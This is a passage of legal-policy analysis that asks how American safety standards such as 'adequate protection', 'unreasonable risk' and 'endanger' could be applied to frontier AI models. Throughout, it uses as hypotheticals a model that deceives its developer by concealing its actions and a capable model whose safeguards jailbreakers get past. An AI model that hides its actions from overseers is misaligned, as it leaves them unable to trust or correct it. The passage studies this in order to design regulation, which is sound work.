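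Cars are a better comparison in this respect, because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA can find a defect in a technology that no federal safety standard covers. The agency may compare a vehicle's failure rate with those of similar vehicles. An official could similarly test several companies' models in the same setting and compare how often they conceal their actions. This would help identify an unusually deceptive model, but not a tendency to deceive that all the models share.

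Repair is a more serious problem. The Jeep's open port was in a known place, so engineers could reproduce the attack, close the port and test the result. Even then, CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of software vulnerabilities, warned in its note on the Jeep that complex software contains latent vulnerabilities and that updates alone are not enough to defend against them. A model's tendency to deceive may have no single location to repair. It may also appear only with certain tasks or tools, which tests for misalignment may not reproduce.

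The construction-zone recall shows how this can happen with much simpler behavior. After six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced measures to improve the cars' response to closures. On May 18, seven cars entered active construction lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it could find and address the root causes.

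An official would face the same uncertainty when deciding whether to lift an order against a deceptive model. A railway order must state the standards for obtaining relief from it. An inspector can check a standard such as "the port is closed" but might not be able to check "the model no longer deceives." A drafter could instead make relief depend on limits to the model's access and on independent records of its actions.

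The order must also keep up with changes to the model. NHTSA found in *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) that a single set of fixed terms is often impractical for self-driving vehicles because their capabilities change, and it now uses operating terms that it can revise. An AI order that named only one version could become useless as soon as the developer released a slightly retrained one. Under Part 39, a directive covers other products of the same type design in which the condition is likely to exist or develop. An AI order could similarly cover models derived from the same weights.

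## Would "adequate protection" work without a licensing system behind it?

An official who doesn't know what a deceptive model might do would struggle to find an imminent hazard or to justify an emergency order over an unsafe condition. In reactor law, that kind of uncertainty counts against the company, because the Atomic Energy Act lets nobody operate a reactor until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finds that it will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". An applicant that cannot show the reactor is safe enough may not operate it.

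### Where the standard gets its content

The Act does not define adequate protection, so the NRC decides what the finding requires. The agency often uses "no undue risk" as a synonym, but that phrase is not much more precise.

In practice, the NRC's rules provide most of the meaning of "adequate protection." Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.40 Common standards* (2014), the agency looks for reasonable assurance that an applicant will comply with the regulations and will not endanger the public. When opponents of the Maine Yankee plant challenged its operating license in *Citizens for Safe Power v. NRC* (1975), the D.C. Circuit held that the agency did not have to make a safety finding independent of its regulations and its environmental review.

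The D.C. Circuit (1975) also considered the emergency systems that cool a reactor's fuel if the normal coolant escapes. The Commission had adopted interim criteria for them and concluded that reactors operating under those criteria gave reasonable assurance of protection, even in a major accident. Experts disagreed, but their disagreement was about specific criteria.

The NRC can therefore change what counts as adequate without a change to the statute. The agency is now rewriting its rules under a 2025 executive order, and has nearly finished proposing the new ones, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* from September 2026.

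### The reactor on Lake Erie

In 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company asked the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, for permission to build a new type of reactor about 35 miles from Detroit. The Commission's advisory committee was noncommittal about whether the reactor would be safe to run. The Commission issued a provisional construction permit anyway. Three labor unions objected that the Commission should have settled the question of operating safety first, and a federal appeals court agreed.

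The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961). It held that the Commission had to make a definitive safety finding before the reactor operated, but that a more tentative finding was enough to permit construction. The justices accepted that reactor technology was changing fast and that engineers might solve some problems during construction. They also noted that the company would have to increase power in steps, with a public hearing and the Commission's approval each time.

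The company's investment could not count in its favor when it applied to operate. Justice William O. Douglas doubted in his dissent that this would hold in practice. He wrote that once a company had spent millions, the "momentum" would be on its side, and no agency would want to be responsible for a white elephant.

For AI, construction roughly corresponds to training and operation to use, but a partly trained model may already have a dangerous capability, and a thief could copy its weights. A statute that required a finding only before public release would also fail to cover the deceptive model, which its developer uses in-house, so "operation" would have to include internal use. The gradual increase in power is easier to adapt to AI. A regulator could let a developer give a model to a few vetted users, check the results, and then allow wider access.

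### Cost and the level of risk

The leading decision on cost is the D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). It concerned backfits, which are changes the NRC requires in plants it has already licensed. A 1985 rule generally allowed a backfit only if the safety benefit justified the cost, and the NRC intended to apply that test when it changed its interpretation of adequate protection.

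The court vacated the rule. It held that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires or when it applies that standard to a particular plant. The agency may also demand more safety than adequate protection requires, and it may consider cost only when it does so. The court added that adequate protection almost certainly does not mean zero risk.

The court's opinion relied partly on a 1973 decision in which the Commission reasoned that people's need for a plant does not make it safer. By that reasoning, an AI regulator would have to ignore a model's benefits even if hospitals depended on it. Judge Stephen Williams, who agreed that the rule should go back to the NRC, thought the court didn't need to rule out considering cost altogether. He imagined an energy shortage so severe that doing without nuclear power would kill more people than an expensive safety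 measure would save.

A court might read an AI statute differently, because the D.C. Circuit based its conclusion on the text and history of the Atomic Energy Act. A drafter who borrows the phrase should specify whether the regulator may consider costs and benefits.

### Attackers and tsunamis

Adequate protection has a good record with latent risks, including those that depend on a criminal's choice. In February 2002, after the attacks of September 11, the NRC ordered all 104 commercial nuclear plants to adopt additional security measures (NRC 2002). The NRC cited only a "generalized high-level threat environment" that had lasted longer than expected, without mentioning a plot against a particular plant or giving the probability of an attack. The companies' voluntary responses had been adequate so far, but the NRC wanted to supplement them and make the measures binding. Plants had to start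 at once and finish by August 31.

The developer of the capable model could hardly defend itself here by saying that its product is harmless until a criminal misuses it, because a reactor is also harmless until someone attacks it.

The NRC's *Security Orders* also lists an April 2003 order on the "design basis threat", a description of the attackers a plant must be able to resist. The idea is useful for AI because nobody can judge whether safeguards are adequate without knowing who might try to get past them. A regulator could specify, for example, a novice with a month and 5,000 dollars (invented figures), and then test whether a model's safeguards stop that person.

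The NRC applied the standard to a natural danger after the Fukushima accident of March 2011, when a tsunami cut off power and cooling at a Japanese plant and damaged the fuel in three reactors. The NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard to Requirements for Mitigation Strategies* (2012) required American plants to prepare for a disaster that disabled every reactor at a site. The agency considered such a sequence of events unlikely in the United States and found no "imminent threat" from continued operation, but it still found the measures necessary for adequate protection and made the order effective immediately. Operating plants had to finish the work by the end of 2016 at the latest.

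NRC officials disagreed about what "adequate protection" covered. *Commissioner Ostendorff's Comments on SECY-12-0025* (2012) supported the order but objected to the staff's draft, which described it as redefining adequate protection. Ostendorff thought that the NRC was ensuring the existing level of protection in light of new information, and that any redefinition should go through a rulemaking with public comment. The final order adopted his basis. He also thought better monitoring instruments for spent fuel pools were necessary, but not for adequate protection, so he proposed requiring them through an exemption from the backfit rule. The staff had applied the same standard to the instruments as to the other measures.

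### How an immediately effective order works

The NRC issued the 2002 and 2012 orders under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2.202 Orders*, which allows it to modify, suspend or revoke a license because of a violation, "potentially hazardous conditions" or other sufficient facts. An order can take effect immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if the violation was willful.

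The licensee normally has 20 days to answer and demand a hearing. It can also ask the presiding officer to lift the order's immediate effect, arguing that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The licensee must produce evidence first, but the NRC's staff must then persuade the officer that they have adequate evidence. The NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) explains that this evidence must be reliable and substantial but need not make the staff's case more likely than not. The officer generally rules within 15 days.

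The order stays in force until the Commission itself decides otherwise, even if the officer rules against the staff.

The NRC's *In the Matter of Safety Light Corporation* (2005) concerns a Pennsylvania company that had missed monthly payments into a fund for cleaning up its site. On December 10, 2004, the staff immediately suspended two of the company's radioactive materials licenses, concluding that the violation was willful and, alternatively, that it raised significant health and safety concerns. Forty-five days later, a panel of administrative judges refused to lift the suspension. The staff could cite a specific license condition that the company had broken, which an official could not do against an unlicensed AI developer.

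### What the phrase would do for AI

If AI developers needed a license, the "adequate protection" standard would work well for the capable model. The developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough, and tests in which a novice got past them would count heavily against the developer. The regulator would not need to estimate how many people might try to build a weapon in the next 18 months.

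The improvement is even greater for the deceptive model. A developer that cannot explain why its model hid its actions would struggle to give reasonable assurance about what the model will do next. The regulator could withhold approval, or limit it to work that staff can check independently.

"Adequate protection" would not cover the diffuse harm, because losing 60 dollars does not endanger anyone's health or safety. A drafter would have to extend the protection to property or financial interests.

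The developer carries the burden in the first two cases only because it is applying for permission. If the model is already running and the law requires no license, the regulator has no application to refuse, so it must issue an order and defend a finding that protection is inadequate. Even in nuclear law, the NRC's staff carry the burden of persuasion for such an order. With the deceptive model, the official would again have to explain what harm the concealment threatens.

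### The missing baseline

An official would also need something to compare the model with. Suppose a developer reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from the 6.2 percent in Gray Swan's tests to 1 percent. A person who made 100 independent attempts would still have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The official couldn't tell from the word "adequate" whether that is good enough.

A reactor regulator can look up which accidents a plant must withstand and which limits its equipment must meet. The NRC wrote in its 2012 order that compliance with its requirements "presumptively assures adequate protection". AI has no comparable set of agreed requirements. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework, which sets out how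 a developer intends to manage serious risks, could provide a baseline of sorts. But if the developer writes its own framework, an official can check whether the company kept its promises much more easily than whether those promises were adequate.

The NRC never reduced "adequate protection" to a formula. In the D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989), the challengers argued that the revised backfit rule needed "objective criteria" to separate adequate protection from extra safety, but the court upheld the rule on its face. More than 20 years later, the first recommendation of the NRC's Fukushima task force was to establish a "logical, systematic, and coherent" framework for adequate protection. So a regulator can use an imprecise standard for a long time, at least if it also has detailed rules and licenses.

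### Approval before release, or a veto

Some advocates want the government to judge AI models before companies use them. In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and allied organizations asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before deployment. They did not ask for licenses by name, but the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, would require approval before an advanced model is released. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models. The case for advance approval is strongest when a developer knows little about its own model, because without approval the public bears the risk of that ignorance.

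A developer could reply that an official who never has to specify what would be adequate can keep refusing indefinitely. A developer could make the same complaint about the FRONTIER Act's phrase "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." The complaint also raises a constitutional question about how much lawmaking Congress may delegate to an agency.

The history of backfitting gives the complaint some support. A loosely worded rule let officials ask for too much and also for too little. From 1970 it allowed the NRC and its predecessor to order changes that offered "substantial, additional protection" required for public safety, with little further guidance. In 1985 the chairman of the NRC's regulatory reform task force wrote that the staff's demands had cost consumers billions of dollars and caused "paralyzing delay". But the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three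 Mile Island had criticized the same rule for not requiring the agency to consider systematically whether older plants needed improvement.

The Lake Erie case suggests that a regulator can start regulating before its standards are mature. The Atomic Energy Commission knew too little in 1956 to make a definitive finding about that reactor, but it could control each step towards full power. Published standards can also serve some of the functions of a license, as they do for carmakers, who certify their own vehicles.

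An AI statute with neither licenses nor standards would leave officials and developers arguing over the word "adequate" in every case. If Congress wanted to use "adequate protection" without licensing, it could require the agency to publish standards first, including a description of the attacker that safeguards must resist. An official could then base an emergency order on test results showing that a model did not meet those standards.

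## Does "unreasonable risk" work for a model with large benefits?

A reactor regulator may not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires, but an official who must find an "unreasonable risk" usually has to. The official normally weighs the probability and severity of harm against the cost of preventing it and any benefits that people would lose. This comparison is awkward for a frontier model because the same system may help millions of people with ordinary work and, very rarely, help someone build a weapon. If its benefits count, they could outweigh any risk short of a fairly likely catastrophe.

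However, the comparison differs between consumer products, vehicles and toxic chemicals, and for chemicals Congress changed it in 2016.

### Consumer products

In *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in New Orleans, applied the balancing test to a type of foam home insulation. Installers pumped the foam into the walls of houses, where it gave off formaldehyde gas. In 1982 the Commission banned it from homes and schools because it found that the foam posed unreasonable risks of cancer and of irritation to the eyes, nose and throat.

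Under the court's test, a rule may stand if the severity of the injury, adjusted for its likelihood, offsets the harm the rule does to manufacturers and consumers. The test came from a 1978 case about swimming-pool slides, *Aqua Slide 'N' Dive Corp. v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*. In that case, the Commission had shown a one in 10 million risk of spinal injury to adults who slid headfirst.

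The Commission estimated that living with the foam for nine years would cause up to 51 extra cancers per million people. The court rejected the data behind that figure. Of the 1,164 homes that supplied air measurements, 827 belonged to people who had complained about the foam, so the sample was not typical. The only cancer data in the calculation came from one experiment, in which 103 of 240 rats developed nasal tumors after breathing far higher doses than residents would. The companies also relied on the Supreme Court's 1980 Benzene decision, about a workplace chemical, but the court did not need that argument to reach its decision.

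The court also rejected the irritation finding. An expert committee had estimated that somewhat under 20 percent of people might react to 0.25 parts per million of formaldehyde, but insulated homes averaged 0.08. The court called the estimate "worth exactly nothing" and held that an agency must predict the likelihood of injury "at least in general terms". The ban ended when the government's chief Supreme Court lawyer decided not to appeal, although he told the Commission he did not disagree with its merits, according to CPSC's *Ban On UFFI Lifted*.

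An official acting against the capable model could make the same mistake as the Commission. Safeguard tests by expert jailbreakers might overstate what a typical novice could do, much as the complaint homes overstated typical exposure. But the official would need only a general estimate, not one as exact as 51 in a million. For the deceptive model, the official could not make even a general estimate.

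### Vehicles

NHTSA won with much less calculation in the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977). The case concerned the pitman arm, a steering part that could break on 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs and leave the driver without control. NHTSA ordered General Motors to notify the owners. The company argued that the arms broke only at low speeds, mostly during parking. Its expert predicted about two injuries, and less than a 1 percent chance of a single death, over the remaining life of roughly 40,000 cars. The trial court ruled for General Motors.

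The appeals court reversed that decision in a very short opinion. The company had sold six times as many replacement arms for these Cadillacs as for those of adjacent years, arms had failed while people were driving, and a failure meant the driver lost control. Nobody disputed those facts, and the court held, without weighing costs, that they showed an unreasonable risk of accidents.

Judge Harold Leventhal, who dissented in part, described the test as a "commonsense" balance of safety against economic cost. He would have let General Motors try to prove that the failures were not dangerous, although he found the company's prediction unconvincing because it relied on 64 confirmed failures when sales of replacement parts suggested thousands.

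In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (D.D.C. 1987), the federal trial court in Washington later read the pitman arm case to mean that any defect involving loss of control is presumptively an unreasonable risk. An official might apply that presumption to the deceptive model, whose developer has arguably lost some control over it, but the analogy is imperfect because the danger of failed steering is obvious and the Cadillac parts had failed many times. NHTSA's order also required only a notice to owners, who could keep driving, so the pitman arm case would better support an order to disclose a model's deception than an order to halt the model.

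### Toxic chemicals before and after 2016

The original Toxic Substances Control Act required EPA to control unreasonable risks by the "least burdensome" means. In 1989 EPA banned most asbestos products in stages. It expected the ban to save 148 or 202 lives, depending on how it valued future benefits, and to cost $450 million to $800 million.

In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit sent EPA's asbestos rule back to the agency. EPA had compared a complete ban with no further regulation, without calculating what milder measures would achieve. It had also declined to assess the harm from substitutes, some of which were known carcinogens. For asbestos pipe, the ban would have saved about three lives at a cost of $43 million to $76 million each. EPA argued that the lives saved after 2000, which it had not counted, justified the cost. The court replied that unquantified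 benefits could decide a close case but were not a "trump card".

Rothschild (2024) writes that after that ruling, EPA never again tried to ban a chemical under the Act, and many people considered the statute a dead letter.

Since Congress amended the Act in 2016, the U.S. Code has required EPA to decide whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". If it does, EPA must regulate the chemical enough to eliminate that risk. EPA considers costs and benefits only when it chooses among restrictions, and it no longer has to pick the least burdensome one. It can also grant a temporary exemption for a critical use that has no feasible safer alternative.

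EPA may also have to evaluate uses of a chemical that continue after its manufacture ends. EPA (2021) planned a supplementary evaluation of asbestos after a federal appeals court held that the agency should not have excluded such uses. The nearest equivalent in AI would be the continued use of a model that people downloaded before its developer withdrew it.

EPA needs less evidence if it only wants a company to test a chemical. The D.C. Circuit held in *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA* (1988) that a "more-than-theoretical" basis for suspecting an unreasonable risk was enough. A similar provision would suit the deceptive model, because an official could order further tests before anyone had a firm estimate of the danger.

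### An example with numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that the capable model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm, so the expected loss is $500 million a year. Its users gain $2 billion a year. Better safeguards would cost $100 million a year and halve the chance of that harm.

| Option | Expected harm per year | Safeguard costs and lost benefits per year | Total per year |
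|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model as it is | $500 million | None | $500 million |
| Require better safeguards | $250 million | $100 million | $350 million |
| Halt the model | None | $2 billion | $2 billion |

If the only options are to halt the model or leave it alone, the risk looks reasonable, because the benefits are four times the expected loss. The chance of disaster would have to exceed 4 percent a year to change that. But the risk looks unreasonable if safeguards are also an option, since a developer that refuses them saves 100 million dollars and exposes other people to 250 million dollars of avoidable expected harm. A court following the asbestos decision would probably reject a halt if the official had not first considered the safeguards.

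A shorter halt does not improve the balance by itself. Over 30 days, users would lose about $164 million in benefits to avoid $41 million in expected harm. The official would have to justify the order by what it made possible, such as a repair that the developer could not or would not make while the model was running.

Substitutes could reverse the result. If users could get 90 percent of the benefits from a safer rival, a halt would cost only 200 million dollars a year and avoid 500 million in harm. If the rival were just as dangerous and everyone switched to it, the halt would not reduce the harm.

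Suppose instead that the official may not count benefits when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable, as under the 2016 chemical law. The official would then have to ignore the 2 billion dollars in benefits, and a 1 percent yearly chance of a 50-billion-dollar disaster is hard to call reasonable. Benefits would still matter in choosing a remedy, so the official would probably order better safeguards. This approach suits an emergency better than weighing risks against benefits from the start, because the official could act without first calculating the model's value to the economy.

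### One product with many uses

How the law treats benefits is especially important for general-purpose models. EPA could consider asbestos product by product, and it left some uses, such as rocket engines, out of the ban. A model uses the same weights to help a hospital write letters and to answer a would-be poisoner, so switching it off stops both.

Critics of AI bills have stressed this point. Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is amended* imagines a 1984 law that made computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm done with their machines, and argues that the industry would be worse for it. Project DISCO, which opposed New York's bill, objected that developers cannot anticipate the vast range of ways others may use a model. A comment quoted in *Guide to SB 1047* said California's bill might effectively outlaw capable models with weak safeguards even if they benefited society on net.

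The objection is strongest against a complete halt. If an order only required the developer to block certain virology questions from users it had not vetted, the hospital could still use the model for its letters. The official would weigh only the benefits that the order removed, mainly those to researchers waiting for access. An official who can write a narrow order is therefore much more likely to pass the balancing test. If the model's weights were already public, such an order would do little, and the developer's argument about lost benefits would be stronger.

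Benefits are also hard to estimate, and the developer has most of the information. It might point to cures that its model could one day help discover. By the reasoning in the asbestos case, such a claim could influence a close decision but should not excuse unlimited risk.

The diffuse harm is easier to weigh because the losses have already occurred. A model whose errors cost each user $60 may still be worth having if it also saves each user $200. If a confirmation step costing $5 per user would prevent most of the errors, leaving it out is unreasonable in the ordinary sense. But the consumer product statute would not cover a purely financial loss.

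### Rare and extreme losses

A simple balance of risks and benefits gives equal weight to a 1 percent chance of losing 50 billion dollars, a one in 10,000 chance of losing 5 trillion, and a certain loss of 500 million. There are good reasons to treat them differently. No developer could compensate the victims of a 5-trillion-dollar disaster, and some losses are irreversible. Estimates of very small probabilities are also unreliable. If the true chance of the largest disaster were one in 1,000, the expected loss would be 5 billion dollars a year, more than twice the model's benefits.

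A statute could set a limit that benefits cannot override, such as a one in 1,000 yearly chance of harm above 10 billion dollars. The model in the example would exceed that limit tenfold. A softer rule could give extra weight to large losses. If each dollar of loss above 10 billion counted five times, the expected loss would rise to 2.1 billion dollars, just over the benefits. The choice of multiplier would decide the case, so Congress would do better to set it than to leave it to the official.

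Either rule would also help when there are several dangerous models. Ten models like the one in the example would each pass a simple balancing test, but if their risks were independent, the chance that at least one caused a disaster in a given year would be about 9.6 percent. An official who compared only expected values would still approve all ten, because their combined benefits would also be ten times those of a single model.

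A strict limit could keep a model off the market even if the model would prevent more deaths than it risked, much as Judge Williams feared in his example of an energy shortage. The official would also need evidence that could distinguish a risk of one in 1,000 from one in 100, and current tests of AI models are unlikely to provide it.

### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was an early attempt to put "unreasonable risk" into AI law. It would have barred developers of the largest models from releasing a model, or using it for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Such harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

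The bill did not define "unreasonable risk". It listed four considerations for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, such as the quality of its safety protocol and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers. None concerned the model's benefits. A developer could have argued that benefits should count by pointing to the bill's opening findings, which mentioned advances in medicine and wildfire forecasting and the state's role in securing AI's benefits while avoiding its most severe risks. That argument would have been respectable, but lawmakers left the question to the courts.

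Supporters thought the term "unreasonable risk" was clear enough. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* calls it "an extremely common legal standard" and defines it as a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable. This definition is circular and does not settle whether the reasonable person considers benefits. LawAI defended both SB 1047 and New York's bill, arguing that they required companies only to publish a plan and act reasonably, not to adopt particular safety measures.

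Opponents doubted that anyone could apply the standard. A critic in the Los Angeles Times (2024) wrote that there were no universally accepted technical standards for measuring the risk of frontier models, and that Californians would lose useful tools. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes a critic who feared that open-source developers would be at the mercy of regulators deciding what was "unreasonable".

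Lawmakers softened other parts of the bill. They replaced a requirement for "reasonable assurance" of safety with one for "reasonable care". According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), the change probably meant less rigor but more legal certainty, because courts have applied reasonable care for hundreds of years. Brookings also reported that the attorney general could now sue only when critical harm was imminent or had happened. The bill's text was less restrictive. It limited the main penalties to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety, but listed injunctions separately, without that condition.

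Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He did not criticize the words "unreasonable risk", so the veto is weak evidence against them. But his complaint about basic functions suggests he wanted the law to distinguish between a model's uses.

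### New York's RAISE Act

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, contained a similar ban when it passed the legislature that June. A large developer could not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or 1 billion dollars of damage, caused in specified ways. As in California's bill, the attorney general had to go to court to seek penalties and an injunction.

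This text did not define unreasonable risk or mention benefits either, but it indirectly included part of the balancing test. If a criminal inflicted the harm, the developer was responsible only if it could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm through a different design, better security or safety protocols. The crime also had to be reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. That could have made it hard to hold the capable model's developer responsible, because an attack with a 1 percent yearly chance is foreseeable but hardly probable.

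Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, compared the ban to what the law should have done about tobacco companies, which knew that cigarettes caused cancer and kept selling them. He said opponents had fought this part of the bill fiercely, according to Newsio's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act* (2025). Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom* supports the bill on the grounds that companies should not release models that their own tests show to be unreasonably dangerous. The ban in the June text was broader because it did not depend on the developer's own tests.

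The advocacy group Encode answered the charge of vagueness by saying that detailed technical rules would soon be out of date and that "unreasonable risk" was well understood in existing law. The phrase does have a fairly settled meaning within some fields, but a judge reading the RAISE Act would have had to choose between the insulation case, which requires balancing, and the current chemical law, which excludes cost from the finding. The AI Alliance, an industry group, therefore had some reason to complain of vague standards and uncertainty.

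The R Street Institute's *Multi association letter RAISE Act* (2025) warned that the ban could deny New Yorkers access to beneficial technology and recommended rules against specific misuse instead. AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* questioned why a model that had passed an independent audit should also have to meet a "reasonableness" standard. The text passed in June contained no audit requirement, which removed the overlap but left developers without an auditor's opinion to rely on when judging whether a risk was unreasonable.

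Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and that they removed the ban on deployment. The new version takes effect on January 1, 2027. It largely follows California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law, and replaces "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a "foreseeable and material risk" of certain grave harms.

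The new phrase avoids the dispute over benefits because it mainly determines what developers must assess and report. Under the amended act, the developer of the capable model would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment when it released the model, but the act would not forbid the release, even if the summary described a serious risk.

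## Must the harm be physical, and must it come from one event?

New York's amended act lists the kinds of harm that count as catastrophic. Many safety statutes instead use a general word such as "hazard", "danger" or "endanger", and courts have to decide what it covers. In ordinary English, these words can describe a bank run as well as a gas leak. But judges usually also consider the surrounding words and the statute's purpose, either of which can limit the word to physical harm.

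### Words and their neighbors

Lawyers call the first method *noscitur a sociis*, Latin for "it is known by its associates". The Supreme Court used it in *Yates v. United States* (2015), about a fisherman who ordered undersized fish thrown overboard after an inspector found them. A jury convicted him under a law against destroying a "record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct an investigation. A fish is a tangible object in the ordinary sense, but the Court overturned the conviction. The controlling opinion limited the phrase to objects that people use to record or preserve information.

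A court could read the hazardous materials statute narrowly in the same way, because it lists property alongside health and the environment. Money is property in many areas of law, so an official might argue that a model that sends payments twice endangers property. The developer would reply that "property" in this list means things a chemical could burn or corrode, and would probably win, since the whole chapter is about transporting dangerous goods.

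A catch-all phrase may not cover non-physical harm. If a list reads "death, serious injury or other grave harm", a court could limit the last item to bodily harm because the first two items are both bodily.

### The vaccine-or-test rule

Courts applied both methods to an emergency power in the litigation over a Covid-19 rule. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can issue an emergency workplace standard without first taking public comment. To do so, it must find that employees face "grave danger" from exposure to toxic or physically harmful "substances or agents", or from "new hazards", and that the standard is necessary to protect them.

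In November 2021, OSHA used this power to make employers with at least 100 employees require workers either to be vaccinated or to test weekly and wear masks. The rule covered about 84 million workers. OSHA estimated that it would save more than 6,500 lives in six months.

The Fifth Circuit suspended the rule within days and confirmed the suspension on November 12. Engelhardt (2021) wrote for the court in *BST Holdings, L.L.C. v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* that Texas had a "compelling" argument that an airborne virus was outside the power altogether. He thought the neighboring words suggested poison, and that OSHA was stretching them to cover a virus that was present throughout society and did not threaten the lives of most employees. OSHA also could not easily call Covid-19 a "new hazard", because it had told another court in 2020 that the disease was a "recognized hazard".

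Engelhardt also doubted that the danger was grave, since the effects of the disease ranged from mild to critical and most Americans aged 12 and older had received at least one vaccine dose. He cited an earlier case in which OSHA had concluded that a chemical is not a grave danger merely because it can cause cancer at high exposure. He held that OSHA had to show exposure, or at least the presence of the virus, in all the workplaces it covered.

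An AI developer could use much of this. A danger that officials have discussed for years is hard to call a "new hazard", because their own early warnings are evidence that it is not new. The developer of the capable model could also cite the cancer example to argue that being *able* to help a novice under test conditions is not enough.

The Sixth Circuit, which took over the combined cases, disagreed with the Fifth Circuit's reading of the emergency provision. It lifted the suspension in December, about five weeks after the Fifth Circuit's decision, because it thought the rule was probably lawful.

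In *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (January 2022), the U.S. Supreme Court blocked the rule again, by six votes to three, but it relied more on the statute's focus on the workplace than on the neighboring words. The majority reasoned that Congress had empowered OSHA to set workplace standards, whereas Covid-19 also spreads at home, in schools and at sporting events. It called this a "universal risk", similar to the everyday dangers of crime and air pollution. OSHA could still regulate special dangers at work, such as those facing researchers who handle the virus.

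The majority expressly took no view on issues it had not addressed, including the meaning of "agents" and "grave danger". It also decided only that the challengers were likely to win. The case is therefore strong authority on the field an agency may regulate, but the majority did not endorse the Fifth Circuit's reading of those terms.

Justices Stephen Breyer, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan answered in dissent that the rule fit the statute perfectly. They quoted a dictionary that defines a hazard as a "source of danger" and an agent as a "chemically, physically, or biologically active principle", and a virus meets both definitions. They added that the statute did not require a hazard to exist only at work. OSHA already regulated fire, faulty wiring and unsafe drinking water, which also endanger people at home. Congress could not have predicted this pandemic in 1970, they wrote, but it had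 given OSHA broad authority to deal with emerging dangers.

The dissent has the better argument about the text, but a developer would rely on the majority. If a workplace or consumer product regulator tried to halt the capable model, the developer would argue that a biological attack is a form of crime, which the Court gave as an example of a risk everyone faces. The regulator's best reply would be the Court's example of the researchers, but that reply would require evidence that this model creates a special danger within the agency's field, beyond the general danger of crime.

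Even on the dissent's reading, software would not count as one of the "agents", because it is not a chemically, physically or biologically active principle. An official would have to rely on "new hazards" instead.

### The long reach of "endanger"

The Clean Air Act is the best example of a court and an agency reading a safety term broadly. Taft's *EPA Withdraws Endangerment Finding, Rescinds Vehicle GHG Emission Standards* explains that EPA must regulate vehicle emissions that "cause or contribute" to air pollution if it can reasonably expect that pollution to endanger people's health or welfare. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that greenhouse gases fit the Act's broad definition of an air pollutant. It reasoned that Congress had used broad language to keep the Act from becoming obsolete. The Court did not decide whether the gases endangered anyone, but it required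 EPA to base its answer on the statute.

EPA made that decision, known as the endangerment finding, in December 2009. It treated the worldwide concentration of six gases as the pollution and found that climate change could increase the risk of illness and death. It also relied on harm to welfare from rising seas, crop damage and other effects.

American vehicles produced only 4.3 percent of annual global emissions. EPA accepted that it would normally expect a larger share before regulating a source of local pollution, but it concluded that contributors to a global problem had to "do their part" even if their shares were small. The D.C. Circuit upheld the finding in 2012.

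The word "endanger" therefore came to cover global, cumulative harm that did not come from a single incident. Other language in the Act made this reading easier, because "contribute" allows for a partial cause and the definition of effects on welfare includes effects on climate and "economic values". An official relying only on the word "hazard" would have much less textual support for covering such harm.

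EPA reversed itself in February 2026, after proposing to do so the previous August. *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) concludes that "air pollution" in this part of the Act means pollution that threatens people through local or regional exposure. EPA also objects that the 2009 finding first judged greenhouse gases from all the world's sources to be dangerous, and then separately found that American vehicles contributed to the total. In EPA's present view, the regulated emissions must be more closely connected to the danger, without counting foreign emissions that the statute doesn't cover. EPA had proposed a new finding about climate science as an alternative basis for the change, but did not rely on one in the final decision.

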